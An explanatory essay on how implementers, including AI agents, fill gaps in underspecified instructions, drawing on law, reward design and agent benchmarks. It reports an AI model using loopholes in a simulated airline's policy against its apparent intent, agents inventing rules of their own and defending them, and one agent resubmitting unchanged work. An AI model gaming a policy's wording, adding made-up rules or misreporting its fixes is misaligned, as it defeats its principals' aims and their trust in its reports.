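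The price formula has no variable for a voucher or a return either. A computer could confirm that every combination of *g*, *d* and *s* has exactly one price and still miss these omissions, just as a decision table can look complete when no column mentions gift cards. The check also can't show whether *s* is true of the right people, so the lecturer with a university address still gets her discount.

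### Questions for someone with authority

Laws often state a general rule and then list exceptions, and lawyers are used to withdrawing a conclusion when an exception turns up. Classical logic handles this badly because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when we add more. If the rule "customers pay full price" applies to Ruth, learning that she is a student can add a second, conflicting price but cannot cancel the first.

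Grimmelmann explains in *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) that Catala, the language researchers used to write the French housing benefit program, has built-in support for exceptions to rules. Lawyers and programmers write Catala programs together, so someone who understands the law can check each rule as it becomes code.

In Catala, the shop's general rule would be that customers pay full price, with one exception for students and another for vouchers. If both exceptions apply to the same order and nobody has ranked them, the program stops with an error. An order from a student with a voucher would therefore stop the program, whereas the programmer's two-step version charged her £73. He could remove the error by ranking the exceptions or adding a rule for customers who qualify for both. But he would then be deciding what the shop offers, which is up to the owner, just as it was up to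 the French government to decide how to round dates in housing benefits.

Grimmelmann also describes s(LAW), a language that can represent an ambiguity without resolving it. Its programs produce a separate answer for each way of resolving the ambiguity. For the student with £110 of goods and a voucher, such a program could list the possible totals for the owner to choose from. But somebody has to notice the ambiguity before writing it into the program.

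Grimmelmann thinks formalisation works best in areas of law that have definite rules and whose users value clarity. Tax is a good example. The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and the tax authority already calculates what people owe with a program written in a language from 1990. Researchers have designed a newer language, M++, and try to follow the tax code clause by clause when they write in it. This should make it easier to see where the program and the law differ.

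A phrase such as "undue hardship" is poorly suited to formal specification, because anyone who turns it into a formula has to replace a judge's discretion with a fixed test, as the law students did when they chose the poverty line.

### Is a detailed specification just code?

Because AI agents can quickly turn a specification into a program, some programmers hope to write only the specification and leave the code to agents. Gabriella Gonzalez argued against this in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, a March 2026 post on her blog, Haskell for all. She thinks that anyone who makes a specification precise enough to reliably generate a working program will end up writing code, or something very like it.

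Her main evidence is Symphony, a program from OpenAI that hands out tasks to coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for it and invited people to have their own agents build it in any programming language. Gonzalez found that much of the document was code written out in prose. It lists the fields of each database record, for example, and gives a formula for how long to wait before trying a failed task again. With the default settings, the wait in milliseconds before attempt *n* is

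delay = min(10,000 × 2^(*n*−1), 300,000)

The program waits 10 seconds, then doubles the wait to 20, then 40, and reaches the five-minute limit on the sixth attempt. Putting this formula in an English document saves little effort, because somebody still has to choose the 10 seconds, the doubling and the limit. Other parts of the document are complete algorithms, written step by step.

Gonzalez then accepted OpenAI's invitation and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in the language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on the simple test task of creating an empty code repository. She also mentions YAML, a format for settings files that has an extremely detailed specification and an official set of tests. She says the vast majority of programs that read YAML still don't fully conform to the specification.

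These failures are weaker evidence than the document itself, since a program can go wrong either because the specification left something out or because the implementer didn't follow it. The second seems to have happened with YAML, and we can't tell which happened with Symphony. Later agents might also do better than the one Gonzalez tried in March 2026, but her argument about who makes the decisions would still hold, because even a better agent would need somebody to write down how long OpenAI wants to wait before a retry.

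The length of Symphony's specification is harder to interpret. The specification is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation, and Gonzalez considers that long. But writing one page of specification instead of six pages of code still saves a lot of writing, if the specification is enough to produce the implementation.

A specification can be shorter than the program it describes. The course notes for MIT's *6.005 — Software Construction* distinguish operational specifications, which list the steps a program should take, from declarative ones, which describe only the result. The notes recommend declarative specifications, partly because they are usually shorter. Meyer's three conditions are declarative because they contain no instructions for choosing where to break a line. "Return the same numbers in increasing order" is declarative too, and much shorter than most programs that sort.

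How much shorter a specification can be than the code therefore depends on how many of the program's decisions matter to the requester. Picking one of the 1,024 programs for the student rule takes ten yes-or-no answers, whether the owner gives them in English or the programmer gives them in code. Almost every line of that pricing code affects what somebody pays, so a complete specification would be about as long as the code. Gonzalez's claim fits this kind of program well, but it fits sorting less well because most of the code in a sorting program implements decisions the requester is happy to leave to the programmer.

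She also writes that specifications "were never meant to be time-saving devices," and she doubts that people will write them carefully if their employers want them as a way to save time. Parts of Symphony's specification read to her like AI-generated text, with many precise-sounding sentences and no overall purpose.

### Specifying part of the program

In specification-driven development, the requester and the agent first work out a written specification, and the agent then plans the work, divides it into tasks and writes the code. Rickard compares several tools for this in *The Spec Layer*. GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro keep a set of requirements, a design and a task list for each change to a program. OpenSpec stores these decisions with the code so that they remain available after the change is finished. Tessl explores whether people should edit the specification instead of the code,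 and Rickard thinks Gonzalez's objection applies most strongly to that approach.

Other supporters of specifications don't expect them to replace code. An O'Reilly article, distributed through Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026), argues that a partial specification usually takes the least total work. A one-line prompt is quick to write, but then somebody has to inspect the result, explain what is wrong, and inspect it again. A full specification avoids much of this but takes a lot of work at the start.

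For a small job, the article recommends stating the goal, a few examples, what the agent should leave alone, and how to tell whether the work is acceptable. Routine work such as moving data between systems justifies more detail because the results are easy to test, while exploring a new product idea justifies less. Detail matters most when several agents pass work to each other, because the next agent will treat the previous one's misreading as fact and build on it.

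Agents can also make a specification less work to write. The article suggests asking one agent to draft the smallest specification that would be safe to build from, with its assumptions and open questions marked. A second agent then looks for contradictions, missing cases, and ways a program could pass every written check and still defeat the purpose. With the student rule, the second agent might well list returns as a missing case, since shops deal with them all the time, but the owner would still have to say which refund she wants.

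The article offers no measurements, but it acknowledges that specifications can fail. If a specification is precise about the wrong thing, an agent may follow it faithfully and produce a coherent program that passes its tests, which makes the mistake hard to find. If a design document stays in the project after the code has changed, an agent may try to follow both, so the article advises deleting anything that only restates the code.

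It also suggests why gaps may matter more with agents. When programmers took weeks to build something, reviewers and testers ran into missing cases along the way, and a senior colleague often supplied requirements nobody had written down. An agent can finish a plausible program before any of these people has looked at it. The article and Gonzalez both hold that somebody has to make the decisions, but they disagree about whether writing them down before there is any code saves work.

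### Examples and tests

The owner may find it easier to give examples than rules. If she writes, "A student with £110 of goods and a £15 voucher pays £73," she rules out four of the five totals we found for that basket. The programmer learns that the offers combine, that the percentage comes off first, and that it applies to the whole £110, and the owner doesn't need to know that these are separate questions.

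But examples alone leave a lot open. Suppose the owner replaces her sentence with three examples: a student pays £120 for £150 of goods, a student pays £80 for £80 of goods, and a plumber pays £150 for £150 of goods. A program that gives students 20% off above any of the 7,000 whole-pence thresholds from £80 to £149.99 fits all three. Two more student examples, at £100 and £100.01, would narrow the threshold to £100. But a program that also limits the discount to £50 would still fit, and nobody would notice until a student spent more than £250. Any finite list has this weakness, because a program can behave differently in a case that isn't on it. The owner's sentence at least covers orders of every size, so she should keep it and add the examples.

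Programmers turn examples into automated tests, which they can rerun after every change. These tests work especially well when an older program already does the same job. In *Fragments*, Martin Fowler (2026) relays an anonymous account of a group that took three days to reproduce the behaviour of the GNU COBOL compiler in 70,000 lines of Rust code. Fowler stresses the value of good regression tests, which check that a program still behaves as it did before. The group could find the expected output for any input by running the old compiler, which they could not do with a written specification alone. But a faithful copy also preserves the old program's unintended behaviour, such as the Gilded Rose's treatment of overdue brie. The shop also has no older program that handles student discounts.

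For new behaviour, somebody has to decide the correct result for each test. If the programmer writes the tests himself, they will reflect his assumptions. If he thinks exactly £100 doesn't qualify, he will write a test that checks that a student pays £100, and it will pass even if the owner wanted her to pay £80. If he never thought about returns, he won't test them. An agent that writes both the program and its tests from the owner's sentence can make the same mistakes, and its report that every test passed would not reveal them.

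A second implementer can help find the gaps. CCC's *Specification-driven design*, a talk description, recommends writing a second program from the specification alone and comparing it with the first. If one program refunds £32 for Ruth's shoes and the other refunds £40, the programmers can ask the owner which amount is right. If both refund £40, the comparison reveals no gap, but both programmers may have made the same mistake, as some of the 27 students did.

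A test can also check a general property instead of one amount. For example, the owner might require that no refund exceed what the customer paid for the item. Ruth paid £32 for her shoes, so this rules out refunds of £36 and £40, and the same limit applies to every other return. When Gonzalez shared her post on a programmers' forum, one person replied that it is often easier to state a property than to build something that has it. Another answered that checking a single result may be easy, but checking that a program always gets it right may be as hard as writing the program.

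The shop can avoid that difficulty by checking each refund as it happens and holding any that break the rule. But refunds of £32 and £16 both pass this check, so the owner still has to choose between them.

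## Is there an intention to find in a case nobody considered?

The owner may have no preference between refunding £32 and £16 for the shoes, because she has never thought about students who return part of an order. People often say that a programmer or an AI agent should do what the requester intended, but this assumes that the intention already exists, which is only sometimes true.

### An unstated view, a settled case and an open one

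Suppose the owner has always meant the £100 to exclude delivery charges but didn't write this down because it seemed obvious. If the programmer asks whether a £95 basket with £6 delivery qualifies, she can say no immediately. His guess was right or wrong before he asked, because she already had a view.

The owner has no view about gift cards because she has never considered whether the 20% student discount should apply to them. If it does, a student can buy a card at 20% off and get another 20% off what he buys with it, for a total of 36% off. He could also give the card to his father, who isn't a student. The owner wanted to give students 20% off, so the discount shouldn't cover gift cards. Anyone who knows her aim and understands gift cards can work this out, and she would probably agree once she saw the calculation.

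Ruth's return of the shoes is a harder case. Some of our earlier examples assumed that the owner preferred to refund £16, but suppose now that she has never thought about it. Her aims rule out £40, since she doesn't want to pay back more than Ruth paid, but they don't settle whether Ruth should get £32 or £16. The owner chose a threshold to encourage large orders, which favours £16 because Ruth kept only £80 of goods. She also wanted students to like the shop, which favours £32 because Ruth paid that much for the shoes. Nothing in the shop's records shows how much goodwill the owner would give up to protect the threshold.

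The specification doesn't mention delivery, gift cards or returns, so the implementer can't tell from it which kind of case he is facing. But a correct guess means something different in each. For delivery, he has to match what the owner already thinks. For gift cards, he has to match what follows from her aims. For the returned shoes, he can make a choice that she will accept, but he can't be right about which refund she wanted, because she had no preference between them.

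More information can settle an open case. If the owner once emailed her marketing manager that the discount was worthless unless students kept £100 of goods, an implementer who found the email would have good reason to refund £16.

### What a sentence reveals about its writer

Guessing an intention means reasoning from evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, describes how this should work:

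P(intent | instruction, context) ∝ P(instruction | intent, context) × P(intent | context)

The left side is the probability that the requester has a certain intent, given her instruction and everything else the implementer knows. To find it, he takes the probability that she would write this instruction if she had that intent, and multiplies it by how likely the intent seemed before he read the instruction. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so he does this for every possible intent and then scales the results to add up to 100%.

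The numbers in these two examples are invented. The first two rows are about who gets the discount, and the last two are about Ruth's refund.

| Possible intent | Probability before reading | Chance of writing "Students get 20% off orders over £100" | Product | Probability after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only students get the discount | 40% | 90% | 0.36 | 98% |
| Everyone gets it | 60% | 1% | 0.006 | 2% |
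| Refund £32 | 70% | 90% | 0.63 | 70% |
| Refund £16 | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 30% |

An owner who wanted to give everyone a discount would hardly ever write "students", so the sentence almost rules that out. But an owner would write the same sentence whichever refund she wanted. Both rows have the same 90%, so the sentence doesn't change the probability of either refund. Only context, such as the shop's earlier refunds or the owner's emails, can favour one refund over the other.

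The formula also assumes she has one of the listed intents. If she has never thought about returns, the 70% is at best the probability that she would say £32 if asked, not the probability that she intends to refund £32.

### Objectives as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of reasoning to robots in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer gives a robot a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and the robot acts to maximise its score. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her formula has no sensible score for lava, and the robot may drive straight into it.

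The researchers suggest that the robot should treat Alice's formula as evidence of what she wants rather than as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to choose formulas that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(stated formula | true aim) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how well the resulting behaviour would serve the designer's true aim in the situations she had in mind, and β is how skilled she is at choosing formulas. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer what aims she might have from the formula she chose.

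Alice was thinking only of maps without lava. On those maps, a formula that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same route, so her choice of formula is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. The robot therefore considers a range of aims she might have and picks a route that does well even under the worst of them, which takes it around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. When the robot could identify each type of ground, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 measurements for each square. It still mostly avoided lava if Alice's formula used the measurements directly. It did worse if software first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the software could mistake lava for a target.

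The owner's position is similar to Alice's. The owner was thinking of students who buy more than £100 of goods and keep them. Every refund policy gives the same price in those cases, so her sentence is not evidence for any particular policy.

This also limits what an implementer can conclude from her silence. The researchers compare their method to ordinary conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. A programmer might similarly argue that the owner would have mentioned a £16 refund if she had wanted something so unusual. That argument is good only if she was thinking about returns when she wrote the rule, because otherwise she would have left refunds out whatever she preferred.

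The method has limits that matter for the shop. A cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. A robot can usually drive around lava, but the shop has to refund Ruth something. The method also can't find an aim that the robot never considered. If the owner would prefer to offer £40 of shop credit, a program that compares only cash refunds will miss it.

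Most importantly, the method assumes that there is a true aim to recover. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on it, describes this aim as something the designer "knows implicitly". That seems right for lava, which Alice would object to as soon as anyone mentioned it, but it doesn't seem right for the shoes. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the agent proposes new situations for the designer to consider, so that she can revise her formula. An agent could likewise show the owner Ruth's return. The owner's next instruction would then be evidence of what she wants done about refunds, although she might not form a view until she saw the example.

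### What the lawgiver would have said

Aristotle discussed how to fill gaps in laws in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that laws have to be general, but some matters can't be described correctly in general terms. Lawgivers therefore write what holds in most cases, knowing that it won't hold in all. When an exception comes up, a judge should correct the law "just as the lawgiver himself would do if he were present". Aristotle called this equity and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of each stone.

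Aristotle's test is what the lawgiver would have put in the law "if the case had occurred to him", so the lawgiver doesn't need to have had a view about the exception. We can often work out the answer from his aims. Similarly, the programmer can say with some confidence what the owner would have written about gift cards, although the owner has never thought about them.

Equity lets a judge depart from what the law says as well as fill its gaps. Suppose a student's order drops from £100.50 to £99.50 because the shop corrects a mispriced notebook before charging her. The rule plainly denies her the discount. The owner might well want her to have it anyway, but a programmer takes a greater risk by overriding a clear rule than by supplying a missing one.

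Aristotle left open how a judge can know what the lawgiver would have said. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue that part of the answer is that people share norms. They imagine a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either.

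She does this because contracts have implied terms as well as written ones. If she broke the vase, her employer might charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. She can predict this because she knows how people around her judge such things. Economists had long explained why contracts have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that contracts still work because courts and shared customs fill many of those gaps. They think AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn.

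Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't propose giving a machine a list of norms, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms vary too much with the circumstances. The boxes might contain medical equipment for injured patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would hurt their chances of recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say there is no easy answer in such cases.

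A norm could settle how much Ruth should get back. If nearly every shop gave customers back what they had paid, even when a return took the order below a threshold, both Ruth and the owner would have reason to expect £32. But that would show what people consider normal, not what this owner wants, and she may have opened her shop partly because she disliked how other shops treated returns.

### Answers that depend on the question

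Asking what the owner would say assumes that she would give one answer. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments suggesting that people often form their preferences while answering a question. Slovic borrows a story about three baseball umpires, in which one calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire best.

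In one experiment, he and his colleague Lichtenstein offered people in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten of losing 5. Both bets win nine chips on average. People chose each about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet priced the riskier one higher.

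Later experiments suggest this happens because people pay more attention to the amounts they could win when they have to name a price in money. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted the finding and repeated the work with controls for 13 possible objections, but the reversals remained.

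Something similar could happen with Ruth's return. If the programmer asks the owner how much Ruth should get back for shoes that cost her £32, the owner may well say £32. If the programmer instead asks how much a customer who keeps only an £80 coat should pay, the owner may say £80, because the rule gives no discount on £80. But Ruth has already paid £96, so this answer means refunding £16. Both questions are about the same refund, so an agent that predicts what the owner would say has to decide which question it imagines asking.

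A good reply to this argument is that preferences don't always change with the question. Two groups of economists finally eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money by being inconsistent. A shop owner who handles returns every week gets some of that experience, so she may develop a stable view after a few months of student orders. Some questions also get the same answer however they are worded. The owner is unlikely to want students to get 36% off through gift cards, whichever way she is asked. The wording may have mattered more in the casino because the bets were equally good on average, although other researchers still found many reversals with bets of unequal value.

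Even if she forms her view while answering, it is still her view, and she has the authority to set the shop's refunds. If the programmer shows her both calculations together, she can see the conflict and decide. He would be wrong only if he thought she had wanted that result all along.

### Groups without a single view

A group may lack an intention even if each member has a clear one. Suppose the owner retires and lets three managers vote on the refund for Ruth's shoes.

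| Manager | Favourite | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | £16 | £32 | £40 |
| Marketing | £32 | £40 | £16 |
| Returns | £40 | £16 | £32 |

The returns manager prefers to keep the old refund code, which pays £40. If the code has to change, she wants a version that stops students from getting around the threshold. Finance and returns prefer £16 over £32, finance and marketing prefer £32 over £40, and marketing and returns prefer £40 over £16. Every refund loses to another one, so if the managers vote on two refunds at a time, the result depends on which two they compare first. An agent could know exactly what each manager thinks and still not find a refund that the managers prefer as a group.

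In his 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'," the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that the intention of a legislature is a contradiction in terms for this sort of reason. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, citing work by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, accept the related point that people's assessments of their own welfare can't by themselves produce a coherent measure of what is good for the group. Somebody has to judge which values to pursue, and some members will lose out.

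One reply is that groups have procedures for reaching decisions. If the managers agree to let finance decide about refunds, then £16 is the shop's policy, even though two of them would rather pay £40. This helps with questions the group has decided, but an implementer can't use it to work out what the managers would have decided about a return they never discussed, unless he knows who would have had the final say.

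Groups can also share a purpose while disagreeing about details, and that purpose can settle a case even when the group has no view on it. The many people behind the European directive on price reductions may have had no common view about leaflets for bananas, but the judges could still use the directive's purpose to decide against Aldi. All three managers would likewise agree that nobody should get 36% off through gift cards, but their aims conflict over the shoes.

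### Rules for filling gaps

A court has to decide a contract dispute even if the parties never had an intention about the disputed issue. Default rules are the terms that courts add when a contract doesn't cover an issue. "Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts", a 1989 article by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, describes two ways of choosing them.

The more familiar way to set a default is to choose what most parties would want. Then only people who want something unusual have to write the term down. If most shops and customers would accept a refund of the price paid, the default for Ruth's shoes would be £32. The programmer wouldn't have to claim to know what this owner intended.

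Ayres and Gertner also proposed "penalty defaults". Boardman (2013) explains in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* that a court fills the gap with a term that at least one party dislikes, which gives the parties a reason to reveal information by agreeing on something else. Suppose the programmer tells the owner that, unless she says otherwise, students who return goods will get the full list price. She knows how many coats students return in October and would lose money on each one, so she has a reason to ask for a different rule.

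But this works only if she notices the warning and understands its consequences. If the programmer has spotted the problem with returns and she hasn't, the pressure should be on him because he is better informed. She could agree to pay for the work only after he has listed the cases he had to decide himself. According to Boardman, major scholars have argued over which real legal rules, if any, are penalty defaults, so clear examples are hard to find.

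Choosing what most parties would want is difficult when a gap concerns only how they divide the money, as when a contract leaves out the price. Ben-Shahar (2009) points out in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* that many gaps are like this, and that no answer is then best for both parties together. He considers filling such gaps in favour of the party with more bargaining power, since the two would probably have agreed to that. Ruth's refund is partly such a gap because every extra pound she gets is a pound less for the shop. The shop writes its own terms and Ruth can only accept them or shop elsewhere, so Ben-Shahar's approach might give her £16.

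Default rules also have to suit many different people. Schwartz and Scott, in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, note that judges developed only a few of them over several centuries, and that courts can apply these almost without regard to context. For example, one rule sets damages at the difference between the market price and the contract price, so a court needs only those two numbers. An AI agent that thousands of shops use might need similarly simple defaults for cases it can't settle, but it could do better in a shop where it can read the old refund records and the owner's emails.

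An implementer who has a duty to follow instructions still needs rules for filling gaps in them. Richard Craswell argued in 1989 that theories which base contract law on the morality of promising give no guidance on how courts should fill gaps, as Stone (2026) notes in *Democratic Defaults*. The programmer can keep his promise to carry out the owner's instruction and still have to decide what refund to give in a case the instruction doesn't cover.

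### The airline that didn't allow changes

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a case that shows how much depends on what we assume a requester intended. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 on τ2-bench, in which a model serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. The simulated airline's policy barred changes to basic economy bookings but let all passengers change cabin. When a passenger with a basic economy ticket wanted a different flight, Claude upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed for other cabins. In other conversations it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification.

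Refusal was the test's correct answer, so these conversations counted as failures. Anthropic called the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. But in the model's *System Card* (2025), a report on its abilities and safety, the company wrote that Claude had exploited loopholes and acted against the "apparent intent" of the policies.

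If the airline had already decided that passengers with basic tickets should never change flights, the system card's description is right, because the airline stated its policy badly and Claude did something the airline didn't want.

Perhaps nobody had thought of combining an upgrade with a change, but the airline's reason for barring changes still determines whether Claude should have helped. If the airline sells inflexible tickets cheaply so that people who want flexibility will pay more, a passenger who upgrades has paid for it, and Claude served both her and the airline well. But Anthropic mentions that the sequence could end with moving the passenger back to a cheaper cabin. If the airline refunded the difference, she would get the flexibility for nothing, which would defeat the rule's purpose. If the airline instead barred changes because it wants to know early how many people will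 be on each flight, the upgrade doesn't help with that, and Claude should have refused.

Or the airline may have had no view, and nothing may have settled the question. There would then be no intention for Claude to follow or defy. A refusal and an upgrade would both be defensible, and someone at the airline would have to choose a policy for the next passenger.

The wording helps only a little. According to the passage Claude quoted in its reasoning, passengers could change cabin "without changing the flights". An author who wanted to stop every change might add those words as a restriction, but one who didn't mind later changes might add them to explain that an upgrade doesn't require a new flight. The stricter author is probably a little more likely to use the phrase, so it counts slightly against the upgrade.

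The airline is fictional, so the only real intentions are those of the people who wrote the test. They wanted the model to refuse, which seems to favour the strict reading. But Anthropic says Claude's solution was "unanticipated". The test writers may have marked refusal as correct while thinking only of direct requests for a change, much as Alice chose her formula while thinking only of grass and dirt.

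Anthropic also made a version of the airline test that corrected for the loopholes and other errors. Claude's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and the score of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 70% to 77.4%. Because the company made several corrections at once, these results don't show how much the loopholes alone had lowered either model's score.

Anthropic advises companies to write policies precisely enough to close loopholes, especially when they want to prevent an outcome rather than one method of reaching it. An agent that follows the letter of an airline's policy works somewhat like a penalty default in contract law, because the airline knows why it made the rule and loses out until it explains. But an airline that hasn't noticed the loophole has no reason to explain anything until passengers start using it.

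Claude stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic added to the policy that the airline wanted to prevent modifications by any route. But the test doesn't show whether Claude had previously misunderstood the airline's purpose or had understood it and helped the passengers anyway. To Anthropic, the behaviour seemed to come from empathy. Claude's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking" in one conversation with a passenger who needed to change flights after a death in the family.

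## How much can AI agents infer without asking?

The airline test was hard to judge because nobody could say what a fictional airline wanted. To measure how well agents fill gaps, researchers need tasks whose missing requirements have definite answers that an agent can find for itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 64 such tasks, called TiGanEval.

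### A payment that had already gone through

The main example is a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again." Retrying would make sense if the payments had failed, but the shop's records show that customers whose payments timed out have usually paid already, and only the confirmation got lost. Simply following the instruction will charge these customers twice. An agent can avoid this by reading the records first and checking whether an order is paid before it charges anyone again.

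The owner didn't mention double charging because she didn't know that confirmations were going missing. But she would certainly object to it, so the requirement follows from her aims, as it did with the student discount and gift cards. All of TiGanEval's tasks are meant to be cases like this, where the requester has no view but her aims and the facts of the project determine the correct behaviour. Human reviewers repaired any task whose evidence didn't establish a single correct behaviour, so the collection should contain no open cases like Ruth's refund.

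Each task has five requirements, which a program checks when the agent hands in its work. Forty tasks are software projects and 24 are research projects, such as machine learning experiments. The first instruction covers at most two of the five requirements, and none in 39% of the tasks.

The agent can read and edit files, replay recorded runs of the program, run experiments and ask the owner questions. Another language model plays the owner, who knows only what a real owner might know. If the agent asks about anything else, the owner is supposed to say she doesn't know and tell it to look in the project. The agent therefore has to work out most of the missing requirements itself.

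### One project, three sets of instructions

Liu and colleagues ran each task in three ways:

- In the literal condition, the agent gets the incomplete instruction and orders to treat it as the complete specification.
- In the partial condition, it gets the same instruction but learns that the owner's messages are only evidence about the project and that she may be wrong about causes.
- In the full condition, the instruction spells out all five requirements.

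The table gives first-attempt results for the eight leading models in the study, three from OpenAI and five from Chinese companies. A task counts as completed only if the agent meets all five requirements.

| Model | Tasks completed, literal | Tasks completed, partial | Tasks completed, full | Requirements met, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 64.1% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 68.8% | 50.6% |
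| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 60.9% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 81.3% | 66.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 78.1% | 58.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 82.8% | 55.3% |

When the instruction left requirements out, the models' completion rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol completed seven of the 64 tasks, down from 41. The files, tools and checks were the same in both conditions, so the agents could do most of this work when they were told what was required.

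Treating the instruction as evidence helped every model. On the first attempt, agents in the partial condition met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements than agents in the literal condition. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because the literal prompt forbids agents to look for further requirements in the project's documents and tells them to leave unrelated faults alone. An agent without those restrictions would probably meet more of the requirements than agents in the literal condition did.

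Agents inferred requirements more easily when breaking them had visible effects. In the partial condition, the leading models met 56% to 81% as many requirements as in the full condition on the software tasks, but only 30% to 66% as many on the research tasks. An agent can discover that a program charges a customer twice by replaying an old order, but an experiment that lacks a proper comparison still runs without errors, so the agent has to notice the problem by reading.

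The researchers also tried making agents write a plan before they could edit anything. While planning, agents could read, experiment and ask questions. This did not raise the completion rate of any of the three models tested. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at 3.1%, while Kimi K3 fell from 21.9% to 17.2% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25.0% to 21.9%. Those drops amount to two or three tasks and could be chance, but the share of requirements met also fell by more than 11 percentage points for each of those two models. Agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote a plan that covered only part of the job, and then carried it out.

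Agents had up to four attempts at each task. After each failure, the simulated owner complained about one consequence, such as a customer being charged twice. By the fourth attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 29.7% of the tasks and the best model, MiMo-v2.6-Pro, had completed 62.5%. Most of this improvement came from the complaints. On their next attempt, agents fixed 37% to 59% of the problems the owner had reported, but they met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the owner complained about them.

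### Evidence that agents had and did not use

To find out why agents failed, Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs from the partial condition, including some by four small models that mostly could not do the tasks at all. In 72 of them, the agent mishandled evidence that was available to it:

- In 25 runs, it made up a rule of its own where the project already had one, and defended it from one attempt to the next.
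- In 21, it replayed a recorded case and the output showed the fault, but it never fixed it.
- In 11, it repaired the instance the owner had reported without repairing the general problem.
- In ten, it built what the owner mistakenly believed was needed, although the records contradicted her.
- In five, it never ran the test that would have revealed the requirement.

In 24 of the other runs, the agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action until its budget ran out. In the last four, a repair broke something that had worked.

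The runs where agents repaired only one instance show how hard it can be to learn a rule from a complaint. In one task, the owner reported that a program had finished reading some data without releasing its network connection. The requirement was to release each connection exactly once, whether the reading finishes, fails or stops halfway. An agent could fix the reported case, write a passing test for it, and still leave the other two broken.

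In one task, Marek wants a program that checks nightly for unexpected changes to his company's computer services. His message describes two past incidents and the reports he would like, but it doesn't mention that the program should open a new record if a problem clears up and later returns. An agent could learn this from recordings of earlier runs.

Kimi K3 met three of the five requirements before Marek reported any problems. GPT-5.6 Luna initially met only one, but it fixed each problem he reported and met all five by its fourth attempt. One of its repairs also met a requirement he never mentioned, because Luna used the project's definition of a record instead of only removing the duplicates he had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol met two requirements at the start and never met a third. Its first repair removed the symptom Marek had reported, but another symptom of the same fault appeared, and Sol then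 submitted unchanged work twice.

The 53-to-67-point drop doesn't measure how much agents lose on ordinary projects. The researchers had AI agents construct the tasks and check that following the first instruction literally would fail, and real instructions may omit less. The simulated owner reports one problem at a time in a short message, while real owners change their minds, drop hints and volunteer information when they think of it. The researchers also did not test any Claude model or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although Claude Opus 5 helped write the tasks.

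### Why good guesses still produce wrong products

GPT-5.6 Sol met nearly half of the requirements in the partial condition but completed only about a ninth of the tasks. Such a difference is normal when a program depends on many guesses. If an implementer has *n* independent choices to make and gets each one right with probability *p*, the chance that all of them are right is

P(all right) = *pⁿ*

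The student rule left at least ten yes-or-no questions open. An agent that guessed each answer correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so in roughly two shops out of three, the checkout would charge somebody a price the owner didn't want.

| Chance that each guess is right | All 5 right | All 10 right | All 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
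| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
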